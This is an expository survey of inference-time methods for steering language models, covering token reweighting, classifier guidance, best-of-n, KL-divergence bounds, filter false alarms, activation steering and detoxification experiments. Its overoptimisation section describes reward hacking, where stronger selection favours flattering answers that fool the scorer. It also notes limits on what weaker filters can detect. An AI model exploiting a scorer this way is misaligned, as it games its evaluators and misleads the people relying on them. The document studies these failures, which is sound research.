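Exact conditioning, applied at every token, makes every finished text acceptable, yet it changes the model's output less than reweighting at λ = 5 or λ = 10 does. It still starts 29% of texts with A, because the later steps steer the model towards an acceptable ending. At λ = 10 the model almost never starts with A, so nearly all the acceptable texts that begin with A disappear from the output. An adjustable method at a high setting can therefore reduce the model's range more than an outright ban with good lookahead.

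This happens because reweighting tokens by e^{λ × value} is not the same as reweighting whole texts by e^{λ × score}. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, give the correct way to do the latter step by step. Each step uses a "soft value", which is the logarithm of the average of e^{λ × score} over the ways the unmodified model might finish the text. For a yes/no score, the factor for a token with value V is then

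1 + (e^λ − 1)V

At λ = 2 this gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.37, 0.45 and 0.18. At λ = 10 it gives 0.29, 0.50 and 0.21, the same as exact conditioning to two decimals, and raising λ further changes almost nothing. Increasing λ therefore brings this method to exact conditioning, whereas in the other method it concentrates the probability on a single token.

### Why a token needs a value

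A scorer that judges only the text so far cannot account for the later consequences of a choice. In the crime novel, the suspect opens the drawer in 20% of chapters and nearly always takes out a knife, or occasionally a cleaver. Suppose the operator reweights against knives at λ = 5 instead of masking the word "knife".

A scorer that doesn't account for what comes later gives the drawer and the letter the same score, so the suspect opens the drawer as often as before, as he also did under masking. About 2% of chapters now have a knife and 18% have a cleaver. Cleavers appeared in 20% of chapters under masking and 1% in the unmodified model, so softening the penalty barely reduced the distortion.

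The letter has a value of 1 and the drawer a value of 0.05, because only one in twenty chapters with the drawer has no knife. Reweighting by value cuts the drawer to about 0.2% of chapters and almost eliminates knives. Cleavers also fall to about 0.2%, below the 1.2% that exact conditioning gives, so at this strength the method overshoots in the opposite direction. Looking ahead fixes the distortion caused by acting too late, but an operator can still distort the output by setting λ too high.

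### Classifiers and Bayes' rule

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) multiplies each token's probability by a classifier's estimate of the chance that the finished text will have the desired attribute, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the rule given by Bayes' theorem, except that it uses an estimate instead of the true probability.

The lookahead comes from how they train the classifier. They label a finished text by whether it has the attribute, then attach that label to every prefix of the text. The classifier learns to predict from the first few words whether the finished text will have the attribute. In one of their tests, the model had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. In another test, on the topic of space, it wrote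 "mysterious ship" because the phrase led easily to "Earth", which was on the list of space words, although "ship" was not.

FUDGE needs only the unmodified model's output probabilities. An operator can combine several attributes by adding the logarithms of their predicted probabilities, if the attributes are roughly independent. To save computing time, Yang and Klein use a classifier much smaller than the model and check only the 200 most probable tokens at each step. FUDGE does not guarantee that every text has the desired attribute, since the classifier's estimates are approximate.

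FUDGE has no strength setting, so it corresponds only to the exact conditioning row of the table. Yang and Klein note that an operator could add one by multiplying the classifier's logits (its raw outputs before conversion to probabilities) by a constant, but they choose not to because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, do use a strength setting, an exponent ω on the classifier's probability:

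new probability ∝ p(token) × P(desired class | text so far + token)^ω

At ω = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and they set ω above 1 to steer harder. In the three-token example, ω = 2 would give probabilities of 0.10, 0.58 and 0.32, with a mean value of 0.72 and a divergence of 0.59 nats. Raising the value to the power ω penalizes very low values more than weighting by e^{λ × value} does. A token with a value of zero gets zero probability at any positive ω, whereas e^{λ × value} never rules a token out.

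GeDi's main contribution is speed. An ordinary classifier has to run once for each candidate token, or tens of thousands of times per step for a full vocabulary. Krause and colleagues train a small language model to predict the next token under two labels, desired and undesired. Two parallel passes, one with each label, give the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule then converts these into the probability that the text will belong to the desired class if a given token comes next. When a 345-million-parameter model guided one with 1.5 billion parameters, generation took 0.095 seconds per token, up from 0.060 without guidance. PPLM, an earlier method that adjusts the model's internal state at each step, took 3.1 seconds.

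However, GeDi's class probabilities can differ from the value in the exact rule. They describe the labelled texts, such as film reviews, that Krause and colleagues trained the small model on, while the value depends on what the unmodified model would write next. GeDi also has a filter that sets the probability of some low-scoring tokens to zero but keeps any token that is acceptably likely to lead to the desired class. This filter is a form of masking, so GeDi combines an adjustable method with a hard one.

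### Expert and anti-expert models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replace the classifier with two more language models. They fine-tune an "expert" on desirable text, such as non-toxic comments, and an "anti-expert" on undesirable text, such as toxic comments. The new probability of a token is

new probability ∝ p(token) × ( P_expert(token) / P_anti-expert(token) )^α

The score is the logarithm of the ratio, and α is the strength. If the expert gives a word a probability of 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.04, the ratio is 1/4, and α = 2 cuts the word's weight to one-sixteenth of its original value before rescaling. Words that both models find equally likely keep their weight. Liu and colleagues set α to 2.0 for reducing toxicity, after looking at how much less fluent the text became at different settings.

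A large ratio can promote a word that makes no sense in context. To keep the text fluent, Liu and colleagues first remove the tokens to which the unmodified model gives a low probability, and only then apply the ratio. The experts can reweight the remaining tokens but can't restore a removed one, so this is a second case of a hard cutoff inside a smooth method.

Reweighting this way requires running two extra models for every token. They can be much smaller than the model they steer, but they need the same vocabulary. An operator can also replace the expert with the unmodified model, which leaves only one extra model.

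DExperts does not explicitly estimate how the text will end. The two models' probabilities do reflect whole comments, and the product of their ratios over all the tokens is the ratio for the finished text. But DExperts also rescales the probabilities at every step, by a factor that depends on the tokens chosen so far. As with masking, this distorts the relative probabilities of finished texts, so the resulting distribution differs from the one that reweighting whole texts by the same ratio would give.

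### A learned value function

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, start from the objective itself, applied to one token at a time. They maximize λ times the expected gain in value minus the KL divergence at that token, and prove that the unique solution is

new probability ∝ p(token) × e^{λ × V(text so far + token)}

The λ rows of the table use this rule. V extends the value of a partial text to graded scores. It is the average score the finished text would get if the unmodified model continued from there.

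They train a network called a prefix scorer to estimate V, and describe two ways to do it. The first, as in FUDGE, is to let the unmodified model finish many texts, score them, and fit the network to the final scores. They prove that under certain assumptions this training aims at the correct value function. The second uses the fact that the value of a partial text equals the average value of its possible next steps, weighted by their probabilities. In the three-token example, the value before the choice is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.42. Training adjusts the network's estimates to satisfy this equality, so it can use texts that another model wrote.

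The strength setting is λ, and an operator can change it for each request without retraining anything. Reweighting adds one call to the prefix scorer per token. In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, the scorer and the model were versions of the same small model, PaLM 2-XXS, so the extra call would roughly double the computation per token. A smaller scorer would need less computation but might estimate V less well.

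Since the method works token by token, its drift adds up over a text. But most tokens don't change the outcome much. If all the candidates at a step have nearly the same value, they get nearly the same factor, and their probabilities barely change.

### Best-of-n

The simplest method, which needs no value function, is to draw n complete texts from the unmodified model, score them all and return the best one. The operator adjusts the strength by changing n. Each output takes n times as much computation to generate, plus n scorings.

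Best-of-n is also a form of reweighting, but by rank. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that it multiplies a text's probability by

n × Q^{n−1}

where Q is the share of the unmodified model's texts that score no higher. With n = 4, the best possible text becomes four times as likely, a median text half as likely, and a text that beats only a tenth of the others 250 times less likely. No text can gain by more than a factor of n, so n also limits how much a single mistake by the scorer can promote a bad text.

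Many papers have stated the KL divergence of best-of-n from the unmodified model as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The drift is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows with the logarithm of n, while the compute needed grows in proportion to n, so strong settings take a lot of compute.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, and the true divergence approaches but never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close to correct when every output is so unlikely that the n draws almost never repeat, which is usually true of long answers with a finely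 graded score.

With a yes/no scorer, the bound can be far too high even for long answers. Best-of-n then amounts to discarding with a limit of n attempts, except that it returns a rejected draft if all n are rejected. If the scorer rejects 5% of drafts, the divergence can't exceed the 0.05 nats of discarding without a limit. The bound for n = 16 is 1.84 nats, about 36 times as much. Using the bound to plot best-of-n on a trade-off curve can therefore make the method look more disruptive than it is.

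Best-of-n can come very close to the ideal trade-off. If A, B and C were complete texts with their values as scores, best-of-4 would return them with probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The mean score would be 0.70 and the divergence 0.52 nats, almost exactly what reweighting by e^{λ × score} gives at λ = 4. Best-of-n does worse when good outputs are rare. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* has an example in which the outcome with by far the highest score has a probability of only 5%, and best-of-n falls short of the ideal curve until n reaches about 50.

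That paper proposes a softened version. The operator draws n texts and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^{λ × score}, instead of always taking the best. There are now two settings. At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, so the output matches the unmodified model, and as λ goes to infinity it becomes ordinary best-of-n. With λ fixed, more draws bring the output closer to q_λ, and the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1 it is at most

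sinh²(λ/2) / n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. To guarantee a gap of 0.01 nats, an operator needs about 140 draws at λ = 2 and about 550,000 at λ = 10. These are worst-case figures, but they show why sampling whole texts suits mild settings better than strong ones.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* proves that, however few the draws, softened best-of-n never moves further from the unmodified model than q_λ does. It also shows operators how to estimate an upper bound on this drift from the selection probabilities alone, by subtracting their entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread) from ln n and averaging the result over many sets of draws. This average exceeds the divergence of q_λ from the unmodified model by less than ln 2. Softening also helps when the scorer is unreliable, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) found in experiments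 with a weak scorer and a large n.

Operators can also apply best-of-n to blocks of text. Mudgal and colleagues draw K continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keep the one with the highest estimated value, and repeat from there. The user sees the first words after one block instead of after K whole answers. Mudgal and colleagues report that this method matched the scores of ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer draws. It also allows more drift, because the bound applies to each block and the limits add up. With K = 4 and blocks of 32 tokens, a 256-token answer could drift by up to 5.1 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing once among four whole answers.

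### Bounded scores

The strength λ limits the drift only if the scores are limited too. Wang and colleagues prove that when every score lies between 0 and B, the KL divergence from the unmodified model is at most of the order of λB. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* gives a short derivation. Substituting q_λ into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(q_λ ‖ p) = λE_{q_λ}[s] − ln E_p[e^{λs}]

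The average score is at most B, so the first term is at most λB. The average of e^{λs} is at least 1, so the second term cannot increase the total. The divergence is therefore at most λB.

The bound is often loose. In the three-token example the scores span 0.7, so the bound at λ = 2 is 1.4 nats, but the actual divergence is 0.16. The divergence also depends on how likely the high-scoring outputs were before reweighting, which isn't part of the bound. A tighter bound for small λ follows from the variance rule. Scores with a range of B have a variance of at most B²/4, so the divergence is at most λ²B²/8, or 0.245 nats here.

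A bounded score also limits how much capability reweighting can remove. The factors for any two texts differ by a ratio of at most e^{λB}, so the odds of any event change by at most the same ratio. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems, and the scores of its answers lie between 0 and 1. After reweighting whole answers at λ = 0.2, it must still solve at least about 77%, even if the scorer gives every wrong answer a 1 and every right answer a 0. At λ = 2, the guaranteed minimum falls to 35%. DExperts offers no such guarantee at any α, because the ratio of two probabilities can be arbitrarily large. For methods that reweight each token, the guarantee applies only to each step, so the possible change over a whole text grows with its length.

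Wang and colleagues also ask which scores an operator should assign to benefit the user most when λ is fixed and scores are capped at B. Although reweighting is a smooth method, they prove that the best scores in their setting follow a hard cutoff, with B for every answer above a certain quality and 0 for every answer below it. The cutoff equals the average quality of the reweighted model's answers.

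This does not make cutoffs more efficient, because the proof holds λ and B fixed and lets the drift vary. In the three-token example with λ = 2 and B = 0.7, a threshold score favours tokens B and C equally over token A. The mean value is 0.60, against 0.58 for the graded score, but the model also drifts further, with the divergence rising from 0.16 to 0.22 nats. A graded score with λ raised to about 2.4 produces the same drift and reaches a mean value of 0.61. The derivation of q_λ shows that, for a given amount of drift, weighting by e^{λ × score} with the true scores is always best.

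These comparisons all assume that the score measures what the operator wants. Wang and colleagues capped the per-token scores of a reweighting method on Qwen3-8B. The cap lowered the scorer's average rating, but at high strength GPT-4 judged the capped answers better than the uncapped ones. This suggests that the uncapped method had been exploiting the scorer's errors.

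## How errors in the scorer limit every setting

With a perfect scorer, raising the strength always improves the average score, and the only drawback is a larger shift away from the unmodified model. Real scorers make mistakes, so no strength setting is safe by itself. A hard block can reject far more harmless requests than harmful ones, and strong reweighting can favour the answers the scorer misjudges.

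### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter detects 95% of harmful requests but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the filter flags 95, and 999,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 9,999. The harmless share of everything it flags is

9,999 / (9,999 + 95) = 99.1%

Blocking every flagged request stops about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one, so about 99% of the blocks are mistakes. Most users would still never notice the filter, because 99% of harmless requests go through. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified if the filter is meant to catch requests for help with building a weapon, and unjustified if it is meant to catch swearing.

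Catching more of the harmful requests would barely change this, because a filter that caught all 100 would still be wrong in 99% of its blocks. The false-alarm rate matters much more. Half of the blocks would be correct if the filter wrongly flagged only about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

The same filter is more precise when harmful text is common. On a test set where half the requests are harmful, 99% of its flags would be correct. If 10% of texts were harmful, as they might be when a pretrained model continues pages from a hateful website, 91% would be correct. A filter's precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to its precision in use, unless harmful text is about equally common in both.

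An operator can send flagged requests to a second scorer and block only those it also flags. If the second scorer has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the two together block 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so about half the blocks are correct. However, scorers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a second check much less helpful.

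Reweighting works better than a hard block or fallback when the scorer gives every possible answer to a harmless request the same low score. Reweighting then leaves the output unchanged, because it depends only on differences between scores. It goes wrong when the scorer misjudges some answers relative to others, and these mistakes distort the output more as the strength increases.

### Why more strength can lower quality

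The average score of the answers never falls as λ rises, because its rate of change is the variance of the scores, which cannot be negative. Their average true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true quality, which is positive when higher-scoring answers tend to be better. This covariance can become negative as λ rises, and while it is negative, raising λ makes the answers worse on average even though their average score still rises.

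Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are poor, with a true quality of 0.2, and 39% are good, with a true quality of 0.7. The scorer rates both kinds correctly. The remaining 1% are flattering but useless, and the scorer gives them a 1 although their true quality is 0.

| λ | Poor | Good | Flattering | Scorer's average rating | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
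| 2 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

This scorer rates 99% of the model's answers correctly, yet at λ = 20 the output is nearly worthless. Best-of-n fails in the same way, because it returns a flattering answer whenever the n drafts include one. True quality peaks at 0.64 with n = 7, and by n = 60 it is lower than with no intervention.

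Researchers call this *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on GPT-3-era models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then selected answers with the smaller scorers and checked the results against the gold model.

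The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, it fitted the formula

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

and α and β are constants that depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so an operator who goes to four times the best KL divergence loses everything gained. If the peak were at n = 20, for example, the gain would disappear at roughly n = 10,000.

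Larger scorers and more training data both raised the gold score. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random noise in the scores would not explain the fall in true quality, which requires a different kind of error, such as rare large mistakes or a systematic preference for something other than quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise are normally distributed, selecting for a higher score always raises true quality, but by less than the score rises. If the noise varies as much as quality does, true quality rises half as much as the score.

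They also used the small scorers to train a model by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty only stopped the process earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers and to spoil them. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or too tight for another.

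### Finding the best strength

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n or exact reweighting, true quality changes direction at most once as the strength increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because quality may improve steadily. An operator who finds a peak therefore knows there isn't a higher one at greater strength.

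In one of their tests, a small model wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the scorer correct on all but the top 5% of its ratings, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Once n reached about 50, softened best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. One would expect the scorer's errors to matter at about that point, since 50 answers have a 92% chance of including at least one from the top 5%.

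They also trained small scorers on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between human raters. When true quality rose and then fell as the intervention got stronger, tuning n or λ avoided the fall. Some scorers' ratings conflicted with true quality at every strength, and for those scorers the best strength was zero.

How quickly best-of-n goes wrong depends on the size of the scorer's errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved an upper limit on how far it falls short of the best available answers. One part of the limit shrinks as n grows, because more drafts are more likely to include a good one. The other part grows as

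√(n × ε²)

where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the unmodified model's answers. A small average can hide a large mistake on a rare answer. In the flattery example, the scorer is off by 1 on 1% of answers, so ε² is 0.01, and at n = 100 this part of the limit reaches 1, the whole range of quality. They also constructed cases in which best-of-n really does this badly, apart from logarithmic factors.

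Their experiments show how much the scorer matters when the strength of the intervention is fixed. They had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer primary-school maths problems and used best-of-n with n = 8,192 to choose among its answers. Relative to the unmodified model, accuracy fell by 5.6% with the weakest of four scorers and rose by 13.1% with the strongest.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that replaces the exponential factor e^{λ × score} with a linear one. An answer's probability is multiplied by

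max(score − threshold, 0) / β

where β sets the strength and the threshold makes the probabilities sum to one. This gives zero probability to every answer below the threshold, so it is partly a hard cutoff, but a very high score earns much less extra probability than it would under the exponential. In the flattery example, a threshold of 0.2 gives a true quality of 0.67, higher than exponential reweighting reaches at any λ. In the maths experiment, the method turned the weakest scorer's 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%, within the margin of error of zero. With the two best scorers it did no better than best-of-n. It protects against a bad scorer, then, but an operator still has to choose β, and the best β depends on an error that the operator may not know.

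Softened best-of-n limits the damage in a similar way. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds its shortfall using a measure of scorer error that depends on λ. At very low λ, this measure is the average squared error over the model's answers, and as λ goes to infinity, it becomes the scorer's worst error on any possible answer. With a perfect scorer, the bounds are better for ordinary best-of-n, so softening is worthwhile only because scorers make mistakes. The supporting experiment was small, using a model with 1 billion parameters, one strong and one weak scorer, and another language model as the judge of true quality.

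In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) tested exact reweighting with a scorer whose accuracy they could set. The model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered multiple-choice science questions about images correctly 63.4% of the time. Each answer was a single letter, so they could calculate the reweighted probabilities exactly, and any loss came from the scorer rather than from sampling. They chose the reweighting strength on 200 questions with known answers, then evaluated it on 4,041 others.

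At unlimited strength, the system is as accurate as the scorer, so a scorer that is right half the time would lower the model's accuracy from 63% to 50%. At a moderate strength, the same scorer still helps, even though it is less accurate than the model. With λ restricted to zero or above, the best λ fell to zero only when the scorer's accuracy dropped to about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing. Below that level, a negative λ improved the answers, because the answer the scorer rated highest was less likely to be right than a random guess.

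Calibration can therefore prevent most of this damage, but it requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known. Such a sample is easy to get for science questions. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino did not test safety, where a trusted judgement of harm is much harder to obtain. A strength calibrated on ordinary requests could also fail on unusual ones, because the scorer may make different mistakes on those.

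### Steering the model's internal activations

An operator can also use *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes in its hidden layers, to move its behaviour in a chosen direction. The strength of the intervention is the vector's length, r. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that for small r, good behaviour increases in proportion to r, while helpfulness decreases in proportion to r².

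They measure behaviour on a scale from −1 (always bad) to +1 (always good). If it starts at B₀, they prove that after steering it is at least

tanh(kr + arctanh B₀)

where k is a constant and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. The proof assumes that the vector changes the model's last hidden layer in a direction that cleanly separates good answers from bad ones.

Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Here the proof assumes that steering adds random noise to the scores of the most likely answers and is equally likely to raise or lower the correct answer's score. These effects cancel to first order, but probabilities depend on exponentials of the scores, and a rise in a score increases its exponential more than an equal fall decreases it. The total weight of the wrong answers therefore grows by a factor of about 1 + c²r²/2, where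 c measures the size of the noise, and the correct answer's share shrinks.

If the gain is ar and the loss is br², both on the same scale of value, the net benefit is greatest at r = a/2b. This is always above zero, so some steering is always worthwhile. Doubling the best strength cancels the whole benefit. However, the slope of the behaviour curve at r = 0 is k(1 − B₀²), which is small if the model already behaves well nearly all the time, so the best strength is also small and there is little to gain. A model that almost always behaves badly also responds weakly at first.

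The two results also give only a lower bound on behaviour and an upper bound on helpfulness, so real helpfulness could fall faster than r².

Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions on the pretrained and chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B. In every case, r = 2.5 was enough to move average behaviour across zero, and they judged the loss of accuracy on exam questions at that strength to be modest. They made the pretrained model less harmful and less racist but the chat model more so, so half of the evidence comes from making a model worse. The curves had the predicted shapes, but the theory predicted the size of the effect less well. The values of k that fitted the behaviour data ranged from 0.5 to 3, while a separate estimate from the hidden layers gave 0.1 to 0.4.

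This theory concerns changes to internal activations and does not apply to output filters. A steering vector affects every token, even in harmless answers, whereas a filter can leave unflagged text alone. The r² loss also depends on noise that is unrelated to correctness. When an operator reweights whole answers, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and correctness. A scorer that tends to give wrong answers higher scores therefore lowers accuracy in direct proportion to λ, starting from the smallest setting.

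### The price of a better scorer

More training data makes a scorer more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much improvement a scorer can deliver if it learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the scorer knows nothing about the others. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 ln m) above the average, so the gain from a limited set of known answers grows very slowly with its size.

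Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further divergence cannot raise this limit and may do harm. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons spread evenly over 1,000 prompts. If p is 1/1,000, the threshold for K is 6.4 nats. Ten times as much data would raise the threshold to 8.7 nats but increase the maximum gain by only 17%.

The proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, although real scorers can learn general patterns and apply them to new answers. Even so, in experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a curve of the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain for both best-of-n and reweighting. They trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard.

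A filter's computing power also limits what it can detect. A theoretical result presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, shows that under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no filter with much less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

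## Experiments on pretrained models, from toxicity filters to tagged training text

Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups tested interventions on models that had only been pretrained. Most tried to reduce toxic language, which software can score easily. The models were small by current standards, but none had been trained to refuse requests, so any drop in toxicity came from the intervention.

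### The RealToxicityPrompts test

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and used the first half of each as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on reader comments, then scores each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. The main result is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

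GPT-2, a pretrained model that OpenAI released in 2019, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the nontoxic prompts. This measure makes rare failures look common. If every prompt were equally risky, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce that figure. Prompts vary in risk, so the true average is higher.

| Intervention on GPT-2 | Nontoxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
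| None | 48% | 88% |
| Masking a list of swearwords and slurs | 43% | 81% |
| Fixed boost for nontoxic tokens | 39% | 80% |
| Further training on tagged text | 44% | 84% |
| Further training on nontoxic text | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 17% | 49% |

Masking the listed words barely helped, since a text can be abusive without containing any of them. Boosting each token by a fixed amount, based on how strongly it was associated with nontoxic text, did little better. Although masking is a hard method and boosting is adjustable, both treated each token the same way regardless of context.

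PPLM uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state. It does take the context into account, and it reduced toxicity much more. Because PPLM is slow, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt. This may have made its results look better, since fewer draws mean fewer chances of a toxic one.

The classifier was a source of error. When the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 texts, they agreed with Perspective API on 80% of them, compared with 88% for human-written texts.

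### Toxicity and fluency with GeDi and DExperts

Liu and colleagues compared GeDi and other methods with their own, DExperts, which reweights tokens using an expert and an anti-expert model. They used 10,000 of the nontoxic prompts and started from GPT-2 Large. To measure fluency, they used a larger GPT-2 model to compute each output's *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average surprise per token. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

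| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 52% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 52% | 32.6 |
| Further training on nontoxic text | 36% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 22% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 13% | 32.4 |

DExperts reduced toxicity more than GeDi and harmed fluency less, raising the average surprise by 0.24 nats per token compared with 0.86 for GeDi. However, a milder GeDi setting might have compared better, because the table has only one setting for each method and GeDi's was extreme. Its exponent ω was 30, whereas Bayes' rule would use 1. At ω = 30, a token with a 90% chance of belonging to the nontoxic class gains 34 times as much weight as one with an 80% chance, which is close to ruling out the second token. GeDi also ran with a penalty on repeated words, which may have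 raised its perplexity further.

PPLM had no visible effect on toxicity here, although it had cut toxicity from 48% to 17% in the earlier test. Liu and colleagues used a larger GPT-2, retrained the classifier to fit it, and chose PPLM's settings on only twenty prompts. A result for one model and one setting may therefore not hold for another. *UniDetox* (2025), which proposes a rival method, retested DExperts on pretrained models with about 7 billion parameters and also found that DExperts' results varied from model to model.

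Human raters compared pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from GPT-2. They picked DExperts as less toxic ten percentage points more often than they picked GPT-2, and found the two equally fluent. The gap is smaller than in the table partly because raters saw one continuation from each model at a time, whereas the table is based on the most toxic of 25.

DExperts also reduced toxicity in a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could access only through OpenAI's API, which returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52% to 11%.

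### What stronger filtering removed

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared three interventions on a pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters. In the first, they removed toxic documents from the training data and trained new models on the rest. In the second, they discarded toxic drafts from the original model, and in the third, they applied PPLM to it. To discard toxic drafts, they generated up to four and returned the first that a separate classifier rated below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-rated draft if none passed.

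Discarding was the most effective single method. It reduced the share of nontoxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 44% to 5%, compared with 25% for PPLM and 17% for the strongest training filter. Combining discarding with that filter reduced the share to 1%.

The training-data filter had three strengths, which give a small trade-off curve. Each threshold is the highest Perspective score a document could have and stay in the training set. Loss is the average surprise per token, in nats.

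| Threshold | Documents kept | Nontoxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss on least toxic documents | Loss on toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter achieved more than half of the total reduction in toxicity and raised the loss on the least toxic documents by only 0.03 nats. Tightening the threshold to 0.05 reduced toxicity by another 11 percentage points and raised the loss by a further 0.14 nats. At that strength, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

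The loss rose most on toxic documents, which is partly what the filter is meant to do, since a model that avoids writing slurs must assign them a low probability. But part of the increase reflected reduced ability. A toxicity classifier built on the filtered model's internal state had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the original model. A model trained on fewer toxic examples may therefore be worse at recognising toxic text.

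Welbl and colleagues also gave human raters 300 continuations from each setting. The raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen and found little change in quality. The differences from the original model were at most 1% for comprehensibility, 4% for grammar and 1% for consistency with the prompt.

The raters disagreed with Perspective API most often about the texts it still scored as highly toxic after an intervention. Most of these texts were false alarms, and the share of false alarms grew as the intervention got stronger and toxic text became rarer. Of the strongest filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would have required removing more harmless text of this kind.

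### Text by and about minority groups

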